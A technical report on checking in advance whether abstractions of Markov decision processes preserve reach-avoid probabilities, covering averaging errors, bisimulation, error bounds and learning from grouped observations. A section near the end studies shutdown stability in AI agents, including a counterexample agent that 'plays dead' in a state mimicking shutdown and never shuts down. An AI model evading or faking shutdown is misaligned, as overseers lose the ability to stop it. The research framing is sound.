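# Checking in advance whether an abstraction of a Markov decision process supports reach and avoid guarantees

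## The question and the terms needed to state it

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of decision-making under uncertainty. It consists of states, actions and, for each state and action, a probability distribution over the next state. Engineers use MDPs to plan for robots, vehicles, network protocols and other systems whose actions do not always have the intended effect. Many of these systems must reach a target without entering certain states on the way, with at least a stated probability. For example, a warehouse robot might need at least a 95% chance of reaching its charging dock without entering the loading bay.

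The full model of such a system, called the concrete model, is often too large to plan on. The agent then plans on a smaller abstract model, which merges states and replaces long sequences of small actions with single coarse ones. The resulting plan has a known probability of success in the abstract model, but the agent acts in the concrete one. The question is when that probability also holds in the concrete model, and how to establish this before the agent acts.

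The question draws on two lines of research, probabilistic model checking and planning with abstract MDPs. Probabilistic model checking is the automatic analysis of random systems against a formal specification. It began in the 1980s with algorithms for computing the probability that a randomised program behaves correctly. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) follows the field from there to mature tools such as PRISM and Storm, and describes a recent shift in which the software often constructs a policy that meets the specification instead of checking a fixed system. Planning with abstract MDPs began in artificial intelligence in the 1990s. In *Abstraction and Approximate Decision Theoretic Planning*, Dearden and Boutilier deleted the least important facts from a problem's description, solved the smaller MDP that remained, and ran its solution directly in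 the original problem. They could bound how much reward the agent lost by this, but that does not bound its chance of reaching a goal.

### States, actions and policies

*Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) defines a Markov decision process as a finite set of states with one initial state, a finite set of actions, a transition function and a set of labels. The transition function gives P(s′ | s, a), the probability of moving to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. The labels mark some states as, for example, "goal" or "hazard". The paper's example is a robot on a grid of six locations. In one location it can try to move east, and it succeeds with probability 0.6 and otherwise stays where it is. The next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. Abstraction tends to break this property, called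 the Markov property.

A policy is a rule that chooses the agent's actions. In general, its choices can depend on the whole history and can be random. A memoryless policy depends only on the current state. Once a policy is fixed, no choices remain, so every event in the model has a definite probability.

The following toy MDP can be solved by hand, but an abstraction of it can still give wrong results. An agent makes one decision, choosing "fast" or "slow" at the start. Fast always leads to a state v. Slow leads to a state u with probability 0.8 and to a crash with probability 0.2. The agent reaches the goal with probability 0.9 from u and 0.6 from v, and otherwise crashes.

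### The reach-avoid probability

The reach-avoid probability is the chance that the agent enters a goal set before entering a forbidden set. The two sets share no states. The horizon may be a fixed number of steps or unbounded. *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (2023) adds a minimum threshold that this probability must meet.

Write V(s, k) for the highest reach-avoid probability that any policy can achieve from state s with k steps left. A short recursion computes it:

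- V(s, k) = 1 if s is in the goal set.
- V(s, k) = 0 if s is in the forbidden set.
- V(s, 0) = 0 for every other state, because time has run out.
- Otherwise V(s, k) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′, k − 1), where the sum runs over all next states s′.

In the last line, the agent takes the action with the best expected next value. Suppose the goal is the location east of the grid robot, and the robot keeps trying to move there. Its chance of reaching the goal is 0.6 within one step, 0.84 within two and 0.936 within three, and it approaches 1 as the horizon grows. Whether the robot meets a threshold of 0.8 therefore depends on the horizon.

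With an unbounded horizon, V is the smallest solution of the same equations without the step counter. It has to be the smallest because a state that loops back to itself forever satisfies V(s) = V(s) for any number, and only the smallest solution gives it the correct value of 0. A memoryless policy without randomisation is sufficient for an unbounded horizon, as Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2021) note. With a finite horizon, the policy must also track the number of steps left, because the best action can depend on it. For example, a risky shortcut that makes sense with one step left may be a bad choice with ten.

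If the agent has no target and only has to stay out of the forbidden set, its probability of success is 1 minus the probability of entering that set, so the best policy minimizes the probability of entry.

The recursion gives V(u) = 0.9 and V(v) = 0.6 for the two routes. Fast has value 0.6, and slow has value 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Slow is the better choice, although it is the only one that can crash on the first move.

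The reach-avoid recursion is a version of the Bellman equation, the standard recursion for the value of a state in reinforcement learning. The usual version, which *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sets out, adds up rewards and multiplies by a discount factor slightly below 1 at each later step. The reach-avoid recursion has no discount. With a discount factor of 0.99, a route that succeeds with probability 0.72 after 30 steps is worth about 0.53, while a route that succeeds with probability 0.6 after one step is worth about 0.59. An agent that maximises discounted reward takes the second route. So a theorem that a policy is nearly optimal in discounted reward does not by itself establish that the policy meets a threshold on the probability of success. Rewards can express reach-avoid if they are not discounted. *A Stability-Based Abstraction Framework for Reach-Avoid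 Control of Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2024) gives a reward of 1 on goal states and makes unsafe states absorbing, meaning that the agent can never leave them. The run also has to end at the goal, or the agent could collect the reward twice.

Dearden and Boutilier argued that probability thresholds are useful goals only in special settings. Their example is a factory that wants a part to be free of faults with probability 0.995. Whether one more test is worth running depends on what the test costs and what a fault costs, and a fixed threshold depends on neither. That seems right for a factory trading scrap against inspection time, but it is less persuasive where a failure can kill someone. Safety standards there often specify an acceptable probability or rate of failure, and the designer has to meet it whatever the cost. Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2025) describe checking such requirements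 as a regular use of model checking.

### Some policy, or every policy

Asking whether an MDP "meets" a threshold of 0.7 is ambiguous. It can mean that some policy meets it, and then the number to compute is the maximum over policies. It can also mean that every policy the agent might choose meets it, and then the number is the minimum. For the two routes the maximum is 0.72 and the minimum is 0.6, so at a threshold of 0.7 the answers are yes and no. (An agent that tosses a weighted coin lands in between. It succeeds with probability 0.6 + 0.12q if it goes slow with probability q, and needs q to be at least 5/6.)

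The literature calls both questions probabilistic model checking. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) defines probabilistic model checking on an MDP as determining whether some policy satisfies the specification. In the PRISM tool, however, a property that begins "P>=0.7" is true of an MDP only if the probability is at least 0.7 under every policy, according to the manual page *The P operator*. Someone who learned the first definition and typed the two-route problem into PRISM in this form would get the answer "false" and might conclude that neither route is good enough. The query that begins "Pmax=?" returns 0.72. Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2021) distinguish the two questions by calling the "every policy" question verification and the "some policy" question strategy synthesis.

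The worst case also depends on the direction of the inequality. According to tutorial slides for PRISM, a lower bound holds for every policy exactly when the minimum probability satisfies it, and an upper bound holds exactly when the maximum does. For example, the crash risk is 0.4 for fast and 0.28 for slow, so the claim that the risk never exceeds 0.3 fails because the maximum is 0.4.

Which question to ask depends on how much is known about the agent. If the agent will run exactly the policy that the planner returns, it is enough to evaluate that policy. If the agent is still learning, or an operator may override its choices, the minimum over policies is the safer number. But the minimum over all policies is often useless, because any robot that can drive into the hazard has a policy that does so. It is more useful to restrict the actions first and then take the minimum over the policies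 that use only the allowed actions.

In work on abstraction, a maximum can range over the possible concrete states behind each abstract state rather than over the agent's choices. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), for example, starts from a trained controller, so the agent has no choices left to make. The abstract model is still an MDP because merging states leaves open which concrete state the system is in. Taking the maximum over the ways of resolving this uncertainty gives an upper bound on the controller's probability of failure.

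### Merging states and coarsening actions

According to *Realizable Abstractions* (Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti, 2025), researchers have no shared understanding of what an "MDP abstraction" is. They have used the term for partitions of the state space, subtasks, whole MDPs and even natural language. In this report, an abstraction has two parts, one for states and one for actions.

A state abstraction is a function φ that maps each concrete state to an abstract state. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a wide, empty hallway with the exit at the far end. The agent's position across the width of the hallway doesn't affect the best action, so φ can drop it, which reduces a grid of N × M positions to a line of M. Such reductions are the reason to abstract, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables in the problem. However,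 a large state space does not always require abstraction. Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2025) report a verification of the Bluetooth protocol on models with more than 10 billion states, which was possible because the models were so regular. Abstraction is harder to avoid when states are continuous, such as the position and speed of a car.

φ must not merge a goal state or a forbidden state with a state of another kind, because the requirement could not then be stated in the abstract model. *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2026) includes this condition in its definition of a partition.

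The abstract model also needs transition probabilities, and the merged states may disagree about them. The standard answer is to average. A weighting function w assigns each concrete state a share of its abstract state, with the shares in each abstract state adding up to 1. The abstract probability of moving from group x to group y under action a is then

P̄(y | x, a) = Σ w(s) · P(s′ | s, a), summed over all s in x and all s′ in y.

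This definition does not specify the weights w. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017) requires only that the weights form a probability distribution over the merged states.

An action abstraction replaces concrete actions, or sequences of them, with abstract actions. One common form is the skill, or option, which consists of a low-level policy, a set of states in which it may start, and a condition for stopping. "Go to the next room" is a typical skill. Cipollone and colleagues use skills that start when the agent enters a group of states and stop as soon as it leaves. For continuous control, *Sampling-Based Robust Control of Autonomous Systems with Non-Gaussian Noise* (2021) uses a different form, in which each abstract action is a target point. The action is available in a region only if, from every concrete state in that region, some control input would take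 the system to the target in the absence of noise. The same abstract action can therefore correspond to different control inputs in different states.

The planner solves the abstract model to get an abstract policy. The lifted policy is what the agent does when it carries out the abstract policy in the concrete model. If only states are abstracted, the agent in concrete state s finds φ(s) and takes the action that the abstract policy prescribes there. If actions are abstracted too, the agent also needs a map from abstract actions to concrete ones. *Option Transfer and SMDP Abstraction with Successor Features* (2021) uses a map that depends on the concrete state and picks a single concrete action when several correspond to the same abstract one. When the abstract action is a skill, the agent runs the skill until it stops and then looks up the next one.

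A lifted policy is a concrete policy that has to make the same abstract choice in every state of a group, so the best lifted policy can never beat the best concrete policy and may do much worse. Coarser actions can also reduce the value the agent achieves. *Speeding Up Planning in Markov Decision Processes via Automatically Constructed Abstractions* (2012) bounds the gap in value with one term for the loss from merging states and another for the loss from abstracting actions. Both losses make the agent do worse than it could, but a more serious danger for a guarantee is that the abstract model gives the wrong value for the policy the agent chooses.

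### How averaging produces a false guarantee

In the two-route example, we can merge u and v into one abstract state m. The merge looks reasonable because both states are one step from the end and neither is a goal or a crash. If u and v have equal weights, the chance of reaching the goal from m is (0.9 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.75. Fast always leads to m, so the abstract model predicts a 0.75 chance of reaching the goal. Slow leads to m with probability 0.8, so its predicted chance is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6.

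The planner picks the fast route and reports that the plan meets a threshold of 0.7. The lifted policy then succeeds with probability 0.6, although the route the planner rejected would have met the threshold. Over a thousand runs, the abstract model predicts 250 crashes, but the operator will see about 400.

No choice of weights, equal or otherwise, repairs this abstraction. Let w be the weight on u, so that the chance of success from m is 0.6 + 0.3w. For every w, the prediction for slow is 0.8 times the prediction for fast, so the planner picks fast.

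| Weight on u | Predicted for fast | Predicted for slow | Planner's choice | True value of that choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.48 | fast | 0.60 |
| 1/3 | 0.70 | 0.56 | fast | 0.60 |
| 1/2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | fast | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.72 | fast | 0.60 |

With a weight of 0, the planner still makes the worse choice, but the prediction for that choice is correct and there is no claim that it meets 0.7. With a weight of 1/3 or more, the choice is falsely claimed to meet 0.7.

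More data does not help either. Suppose the agent tries both routes equally often and estimates the weights from its visits to m. Half of all runs reach m through v and 40 per cent through u, so the weight on u settles at 4/9. With more runs, the agent becomes more confident in a prediction for fast of about 0.73, which is wrong and still above the threshold.

The right weight depends on the policy. An agent that goes fast is always in v when it is in m, so the weight on u should be 0. It should be 1 for an agent that goes slow, which is always in u when it is in m. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes the fixed weights of the standard construction from weights that vary with the policy and with time. The varying weights give correct predictions for the policy they are computed for. For the agent that splits its runs equally, for example,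 a weight of 4/9 gives 0.9 × 0.73 ≈ 0.66, which is the average of 0.6 and 0.72. But the planner can't compute these weights until it has the policy, and it needs them to find the policy.

The abstract model has lost the Markov property, since what happens after m depends on how the agent got there. Cipollone and colleagues meet the same problem with skills, whose chance of success can depend heavily on where the agent enters a group of states. They let the abstract probabilities depend on the previous abstract state as well as the current one, which recovers some of the lost information in many environments. This would not be enough to separate the two routes, because both enter m from the start and only the agent's last action distinguishes u from v.

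*A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* describes averaged models as wrong but potentially useful. Such a model may be enough if the aim is to learn good behaviour quickly, since the agent will find out from experience how well its plan works. But small errors in one-step predictions give little assurance to someone who has to sign off on a threshold beforehand, because the errors can compound over a long horizon. The same thesis cites results in which the error grows exponentially with the number of steps.

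### Before the agent acts

This report concerns a priori checks, which are finished before the agent takes its first action. Much of the work on safe autonomy takes other approaches. A monitor watches the system as it runs and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. A shield restricts a policy's actions to keep the risk of a forbidden state below a limit. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) uses shields in simulated autonomous vehicles to prevent collisions with other road users. Other systems keep revising the plan. Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2025) describe mobile robots in offices and care homes whose control software repeats the model checking as the map changes.

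The distinction between a priori analysis and shielding is not perfectly sharp, because engineers usually compute a shield from a model in advance. An analysis is a priori if it completes the guarantee before the agent starts running, which includes analysing the agent and its shield together beforehand.

The timing of the check matters most when a bad choice is hard to undo. A monitor on the fast route could detect that the agent is in v, where its chance of success is only 0.6, but by then slow is no longer available. The a priori check gives an earlier answer, but that answer depends entirely on the model it starts from. If the true chance of success from u is 0.7 instead of 0.9, slow succeeds with probability 0.56. Checking against the old model cannot reveal this, whereas a monitor that counts crashes eventually would.

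### What can stand behind a guarantee

The strongest evidence is a proof that the abstraction changes nothing relevant. For merged states, the central notion is bisimulation, a grouping in which all states in a group have the same labels and the same probabilities of moving to each group. The states u and v cannot share a group because their transition probabilities differ (0.9 and 0.6). For abstract actions, the proof must show that each skill behaves as the abstract model specifies from every state where it might start, and that the next skill can start wherever the previous one stops.

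Exact agreement is rare, so methods usually replace the single averaged number with a range. Ha and Haddawy, in *Theoretical Foundations for Abstraction-Based Probabilistic Planning* (online 2013), already treated an abstract action as leading to a set of probability distributions instead of one. An abstraction is sound if the bounds computed from it always enclose the true probability. For finite models, such bounds can be computed from a game in which one player chooses the agent's actions and the other resolves the uncertainty created by merging states. For continuous systems, they can be computed from interval MDPs, whose transition probabilities are known only to lie between two limits. Sound bounds can still be too wide to use. Gracia and Lahijanian give the example of an autonomous car whose probability of staying safe is known only to lie between 0.90 and 1.0, which they consider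 insufficient for deployment. They also point out that splitting the state space more finely does not always narrow the gap.

If the transition probabilities are unknown, the bounds have to come from samples and may be wrong. *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* poses the problem of finding a controller that meets its threshold with a given confidence, meaning the probability, over the random draw of the data, that the bound is correct. "At least 0.9, with confidence 0.99" is a weaker statement than "at least 0.9", and the two figures are not interchangeable.

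Experiments with learned policies can cover systems too large for any of these calculations, but they measure only how often a policy succeeded in the runs tried. Applications to physical machines also depend on whether the concrete model describes the machine, which no calculation inside a model can establish.

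## Proofs that a state abstraction preserves the probabilities

The merged state m in the two-route example produced false predictions because u and v lead to the goal with different probabilities. When all the states in a group have the same probabilities, averaging them gives the same result whatever the weights. Bisimulation formalizes this condition.

### Bisimulation

Spork, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations*, define a probabilistic bisimulation on a labelled Markov chain, which is an MDP without choices. It is an equivalence relation on the states, so its groups do not overlap, and the members of a group have equal labels and equal probabilities of moving to each group. In an MDP, the probabilities must be equal for each action separately. If s and t share a group, then for every action a and every group C,

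P(C | s, a) = P(C | t, a),

where P(C | s, a) is the sum of P(s′ | s, a) over all states s′ in C.

The condition depends only on which group each next state belongs to. Two positions in a warehouse can share a group even if one leads to dock A and the other to dock B, as long as A and B are in the same group.

Preserving reach-avoid probabilities requires only the labels "goal" and "forbidden". Let V̄ be the result of running the reach-avoid recursion on the abstract model. Induction on the number of steps left proves that V(s, k) = V̄(x, k) for every state s in group x.

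- With no steps left, the value is 1 in goal states and 0 in all others, so it depends only on the label.
- Suppose the claim holds for k − 1 steps. Goal and forbidden states still have values 1 and 0. For any other state s in x, the values with k − 1 steps left are constant on each group, so Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′, k − 1) = Σ P(C | s, a) · V̄(C, k − 1), where the second sum runs over groups. Since P(C | s, a) is the same for every s in x, it equals the abstract probability P̄(C | x, a). The two models therefore give action a the same value, and the maximum over actions is the same too.

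The argument also works with a minimum in place of the maximum, or with the action that a given abstract policy prescribes. In the latter case, it shows that the lifted policy succeeds with exactly the probability that the planner computed. As k grows, the k-step values rise towards the unbounded-horizon value in both models, so the unbounded-horizon values are also equal. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) proves the version for a fixed policy, which must take the same action in all states of a group.

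According to Spork and colleagues, bisimulation preserves not just reach-avoid probabilities but every requirement in the logic PCTL\*. This logic can also express nested conditions, such as reaching a state from which the probability of a safe return is at least 0.99. For a requirement to be preserved, the labels must include every fact it mentions.

Weak and branching bisimulation are looser relations that ignore steps in which the system stays among equivalent states. Suppose a state z stays put with probability 0.5, reaches the goal with probability 0.45 and crashes with probability 0.05. Like u, it eventually leads to the goal with probability 0.9, and a branching bisimulation can group the two. Within one step, however, z reaches the goal with probability 0.45 and u with probability 0.9, so this grouping is suitable for an unbounded horizon but not for a fixed one.

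### Homomorphisms

Bisimulation compares actions by name, which rules out some harmless merges of states. In a corridor with a dock in the middle, for example, a robot two places west of the dock should go east, and a robot two places east of it should go west. The two states are mirror images, but a bisimulation doesn't merge them because "east" moves the robot toward the dock in one and away from it in the other.

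An MDP homomorphism allows the actions to change names. It consists of the state map φ and, for each state s, a map g that sends the actions available in s onto the abstract actions. In the corridor, g sends "east" to "towards the dock" on one side and "west" to the same abstract action on the other. The map φ may merge only states with equal labels, and for every state s, action a and abstract state y,

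P̄(y | φ(s), g(a)) = Σ P(s′ | s, a), summed over all s′ in y.

The last step of the induction is to show that the maximum over concrete actions equals the maximum over abstract ones. This holds because every abstract action comes from at least one concrete action in s. To carry out the plan, the agent takes any concrete action that g maps to the prescribed abstract action.

Zhang (2026), in *A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning*, describes exact abstractions as maps that commute with the one-step transition. Taking a step and then merging gives the same distribution as merging and then taking a step. Zhang proves that such maps preserve discounted value, and that maps which nearly commute distort it by a bounded amount. The second result relies on the discount factor, which the reach-avoid recursion does not have. (Abstract actions that run for several steps need a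 further condition, which Cipollone and colleagues call realizability.)

### Computing the groups

An algorithm called partition refinement finds the largest groups that satisfy the definition of bisimulation:

1. Put states with the same labels in the same group.
2. For each group, compare its members' probabilities of moving to every group under every action. If they differ, split the group so that only members with equal probabilities stay together.
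3. Repeat step 2 until a full pass splits nothing.

The loop must stop, because each split adds a group and there cannot be more groups than states. It also never separates two bisimilar states. Bisimilar states start in the same group because they have the same labels. As long as no split has separated bisimilar states, each group is a union of bisimulation groups. Bisimilar states therefore have equal probabilities of moving to each group, so the next split keeps them together.

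We can apply this to the two-route example by adding a state w with the same probabilities as u. Slow now leads to u with probability 0.5, to w with probability 0.3 and to a crash with probability 0.2. After the first decision, both actions have the same effect. The first partition has three groups, namely the goal, the crash and the four unlabelled states.

| State and action | To the goal | To a crash | To an unlabelled state |
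|---|---|---|---|
| start, fast | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| start, slow | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| u, either action | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| w, either action | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| v, either action | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

The first pass splits the unlabelled group into the start, v, and the pair {u, w}. The second pass compares u and w again, finds no difference and stops. In the abstract model, slow leads to {u, w} with probability 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, so its value is 0.72. Fast has value 0.6, so the planner chooses slow. The lifted policy succeeds with probability 0.72, as predicted.

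The abstraction here removes only one state, but the reduction can be large in models with many interchangeable parts. Computing exact bisimilarity also takes little computation relative to the size of the model. *Efficient and Modular Coalgebraic Partition Refinement* (2018) cites several algorithms, including an optimal one for Markov chains that Derisavi, Hermanns and Sanders published in 2003. Spork and colleagues describe the resulting reduced models as a vital part of model checkers such as Storm. Katoen and colleagues reported in 2007 that bisimulation minimisation mostly speeds up probabilistic model checking, and a 2025 replication by Ahmed and colleagues, cited in *Perturbation equivalence in labelled Markov chains* (2026), found that it still does.

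The main drawback of partition refinement is that it works on the full concrete model, which may be too large to plan on. *Projection Abstractions in Planning Under the Lenses of Abstractions for MDPs* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2024) describes a method from classical planning that takes less computation. A projection drops some of the variables in the problem's description. If an action changes the remaining variables in the same way wherever it is available, it takes states that differ only in the dropped variables to the same group, and one can prove this without listing the states. The paper's proof is for deterministic actions, but the argument also works for random effects whose probabilities do not depend on the state.

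The proof covers only states in which the action is available. Suppose a robot needs a key to open a gate. If the projection drops the key, the abstract robot can open the gate without one, and a plan that relies on this may fail. Canonaco and colleagues also note that when an action's effects depend on the state, an engineer can split the action into several, but in the worst case the total number of actions becomes the original number times the number of states.

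### States that almost agree

Partition refinement requires exact agreement, so it splits w from u if an engineer remeasures w and gets 0.8999 instead of 0.9. Spork and colleagues point out that an arbitrarily small change can cause such a split, which makes the abstract model larger. The obvious remedy is to merge states that almost agree and calculate how much error this can cause.

The usual measure of disagreement is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Suppose that, for every state s in every group x and every action a, the true distribution over next groups is within e of the abstract one. Take any abstract policy, and let a be the action it prescribes in x. Write V(s, k) and V̄(x, k) for the policy's true and predicted chances of success with k steps left. Away from goal and forbidden states, their difference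 has two parts:

V(s, k) − V̄(x, k) = Σ [P(y | s, a) − P̄(y | x, a)] · V̄(y, k − 1) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [V(s′, k − 1) − V̄(φ(s′), k − 1)].

The first sum is the error made in this step, and its size is at most e because the values V̄ lie between 0 and 1. The second sum is an average of the errors made later. If D(k) is the largest error from any state with k steps left, then D(k) ≤ e + D(k − 1). Since D(0) = 0, the error over k steps is at most ke.

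With e = 0.001 and k = 100, the bound is 0.1. If the abstract model predicts success with probability 0.97, the lifted policy succeeds with probability at least 0.87. The bound cannot guarantee a success probability above 0.9 for any plan, because no prediction exceeds 1. The actual error can be close to the bound. If the concrete system crashes with probability 0.001 at each step and the abstract model omits the crash, the true chance of a crash within 100 steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.095.

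The planner may also choose the wrong plan. It can overrate one plan by ke and underrate another by the same amount, so the plan it picks can fall short of the best one by up to 2ke, which is 0.2 here.

*An Analysis of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning From Abstracted Observations* (Starre, Loog and colleagues, 2022) gives the corresponding bound for total reward. If each reward is off by at most η and each transition probability to an abstract state by at most τ, the loss over h steps is at most 2hη + h(h + 1)τnR, where n is the number of abstract states and R is the largest reward in one step. The bound grows with the square of h because a transition to the wrong state can reduce the reward at every later step, whereas a reach-avoid run succeeds only once.

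The factor n appears because τ limits each transition probability separately. With 50 abstract states and an error of 0.001 in each probability, the total variation can be as high as 0.025. The k times e bound then reaches 1 at 40 steps, so it is useless from that point on.

Tolerances also complicate the search for groups. Suppose three states reach the goal with probabilities 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92, and the tolerance is 0.01. The middle state can join either neighbour, but all three cannot share a group, so there is no longer a unique best partition. Spork and colleagues prove that deciding several such approximate relations is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. (Refinement driven by bounds avoids looking for an ideal grouping and splits only where the answer is still too imprecise.)

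### Why the bound fails on an unbounded horizon

As k grows without limit, so does k times e. A better proof cannot fix this. For example, two states may have the same label, but from the first the system stays safe forever, while from the second it crashes with probability one in a million at each step and otherwise stays where it is. The one-step distributions differ by 0.000001, but the probability of an eventual crash is 0 from the first state and 1 from the second.

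Over 100 steps, the difference in crash probability is about 0.0001, which most engineers would ignore. Over a million steps, which take less than 12 days at one step per second, the second state leads to a crash with probability 0.63. No single per-step crash probability in the abstraction is right for both states, because the probability of an eventual crash is 1 if the per-step probability is positive and 0 otherwise.

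Partition refinement separates these states if the model contains the exact numbers. But the numbers often come from measurement, and someone who watches the second state for 10,000 steps has a 99% chance of seeing no crash.

An unbounded horizon is less of a problem if runs end soon. The same derivation, without the step counter, bounds the error by e times the expected number of steps until the lifted policy reaches a goal or forbidden state, if it reaches one with probability 1. For a delivery that takes 50 steps on average, the error is at most 0.05 when e is 0.001, even without a time limit. For the leaking state, the expected time is a million steps, so the bound is 1, which equals the actual error.

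Researchers have studied such jumps using the bisimilarity distance, which measures how differently two states behave and is 0 when they are bisimilar. The undiscounted distance between the safe state and the leaking state is 1 for any positive leak and 0 when there is none. *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2025) introduces a stricter relation than bisimilarity, which excludes pairs whose distance can jump away from 0, and gives an efficient algorithm to compute it. *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (Fatmi and Kiefer, 2026) then proves that two states satisfy this relation exactly when their distance stays small under every sufficiently small change to the transition probabilities. A designer can therefore check in advance whether a merge depends on measurements being exactly right. The results are for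 Markov chains, so they apply to a chosen policy but not directly to an MDP whose policy is still open.

### Whether an agent still shuts down after a small change

Gunter and colleagues study a closely related problem, which is whether an agent that does not resist shutdown in one MDP will also not resist it in a similar one. Their motivation is AI systems that developers test in one setting and deploy in another, but the two MDPs could equally be an abstract model and a concrete one. They represent shutdown by a set of states that the agent cannot leave, and count an agent as not resisting if it eventually reaches that set. Whether this property carries over depends on what stays fixed when the MDP changes.

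Their first case is an agent that is nearly optimal for a known reward function. The agent may change its policy when the MDP changes, as long as it stays nearly optimal. To compare states, they use a distance from *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2004, online 2012):

d(s, t) = max over actions a of [c · |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + c′ · W(P(s, a), P(t, a))].

Here c and c′ are positive weights that add up to 1, and R(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s. W is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance, measured by d, that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The definition is recursive because W depends on d. The distance d is 0 exactly when the states are bisimilar, with rewards used as labels. The distance between two MDPs is the greatest distance from any state in either one to the closest state in the other.

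Suppose every policy within ε of optimal in an MDP reaches shutdown in at most N steps on average. Gunter and colleagues prove that in any sufficiently close MDP, every policy within ε/2 of optimal reaches shutdown in at most N + 1 steps on average. The proof assumes that the shutdown states are isolated, meaning that no other state in the new MDP is too close to a shutdown state in the distance d.

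An agent that "plays dead" shows why isolation is necessary. In this counterexample, an MDP in which the agent shuts down is changed so that every transition into the shutdown state leads instead to a new state that closely resembles it. In the new state, the agent can choose an action that gives a small reward and returns it to the rest of the MDP with a small probability δ. With a discount factor of 0.9 and δ = 0.001, their formula puts the new state within 0.01 of true shutdown. Yet under every nearly optimal policy in the changed MDP, the agent never shuts down, and it stays in the new state for 1,000 steps on average before returning to the rest of the MDP.

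This is the leaking state again, with an agent that tries to leak. The distance doesn't capture this because c′ is below 1, which gives very little weight to differences that appear only after a long wait.

In their second case the policy is a fixed function, such as a language model, and the states are points in a space of numerical representations of its input. Safety is now the probability of eventually shutting down. The distance between MDPs adds up the changes in the transition probabilities and the changes in the positions of the states, with the positions weighted by how quickly the policy's action probabilities can change. Gunter and colleagues prove that the shutdown probability can't drop suddenly. For small enough changes, the drop is less than the size of the change times

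L · (1 + L) · (number of shutdown states), with L = 1 / (1 − λ),

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix on the states from which shutdown is still possible. If the agent tends to wander for a long time before shutting down, λ is close to 1. For λ = 0.99 and one shutdown state, the factor is 100 × 101 = 10,100, so a total change of one millionth can lower the shutdown probability by at most about 0.01.

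The probability of eventual shutdown can, however, jump upwards. If the agent is stuck in a bad state for ever, adding any chance of moving from there to shutdown raises that probability from 0 to 1. This is desirable when the absorbing state is shutdown, but the same jump can happen when it is a crash. For a fixed policy, a guarantee of reaching a target therefore weakens gradually as the model's errors grow, while even a tiny error can invalidate a guarantee of avoiding a hazard for ever. A designer who needs to guarantee avoidance has to show that the dangerous transition is impossible, not just rare, or accept a guarantee that covers only a finite horizon.

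Gunter and colleagues acknowledge limits to their results. The changes that the theorems allow may be impractically small. An agent that eventually shuts down may resist first or do harm on the way. Any MDP also passes their test if an engineer adds a 1/N chance of shutdown to every step, which nobody would regard as a solution to AI safety. In the first case, with 1,000 states in each MDP, computing the distance takes roughly 10¹⁶ operations per action under the worst-case running time they cite, before counting repetitions for accuracy. The second case avoids that computation, but a more capable language model may represent test inputs and real inputs more differently, which increases the distance that the theorem has to cover.

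### When the agent sees only the groups

So far the designer has known the concrete model and computed the abstract one from it. The abstract model is then an MDP by construction, and the k times e bound holds whatever averaging weights the designer used. The problem is harder for an agent that must learn the abstract model from experience and observes only the group φ(s), not the state s.

This agent faces a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, in which the true state is hidden and the agent observes only the group. As with the merged state m, the history can matter, so the sequence of groups need not have the Markov property. Canonaco and colleagues warn that treating such a process as Markov can lead to poor performance. In a POMDP, a policy that uses only the latest observation can be arbitrarily bad. As Starre and colleagues note, the history does not matter under exact bisimulation,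 because all members of a group lead to the next groups with the same probabilities.

Starre and colleagues use a four-state example to show how this affects data. States 1 and 2 form group A, while B and C contain one state each. The agent starts in state 1, from which it moves to B with probability 0.6 and to C with probability 0.4. From B it always returns to state 1. After a visit to C, its next move from A goes to B with probability 0.4. The second move from A therefore goes to B with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If the first two moves from A were independent, both would go to B with probability 0.6 × 0.52 = 0.312, but the actual probability is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

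Standard guarantees for learning a model rely on inequalities for independent samples, such as Hoeffding's. An existing proof extends these guarantees to ordinary MDPs, where samples from one state are not fully independent, but it requires the samples to be identically distributed. Samples from a group of states are neither independent nor identically distributed. Starre and colleagues therefore use the Azuma-Hoeffding inequality, which only requires each sample's deviation from its expected value to average zero given everything that came before. This condition holds because the next group always follows the transition probabilities of the agent's current concrete state.

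The repair requires about four times as many samples as independent sampling would. For n abstract states and N samples of one action in one group, the chance that the estimated probabilities are off by more than ε in total (adding up the absolute errors) is at most 2ⁿ · exp(−Nε²/8). With independent samples, the exponent would be −Nε²/2. For ten abstract states, a total error of 0.1 and a 1% chance of exceeding it, the agent needs about 9,200 samples instead of 2,300. But a total error of 0.1 corresponds to a total variation of 0.05, for which the k times e bound is 0.5 after ten steps. Reducing the total variation to 0.001 would take about 23 million samples for each action in each group.

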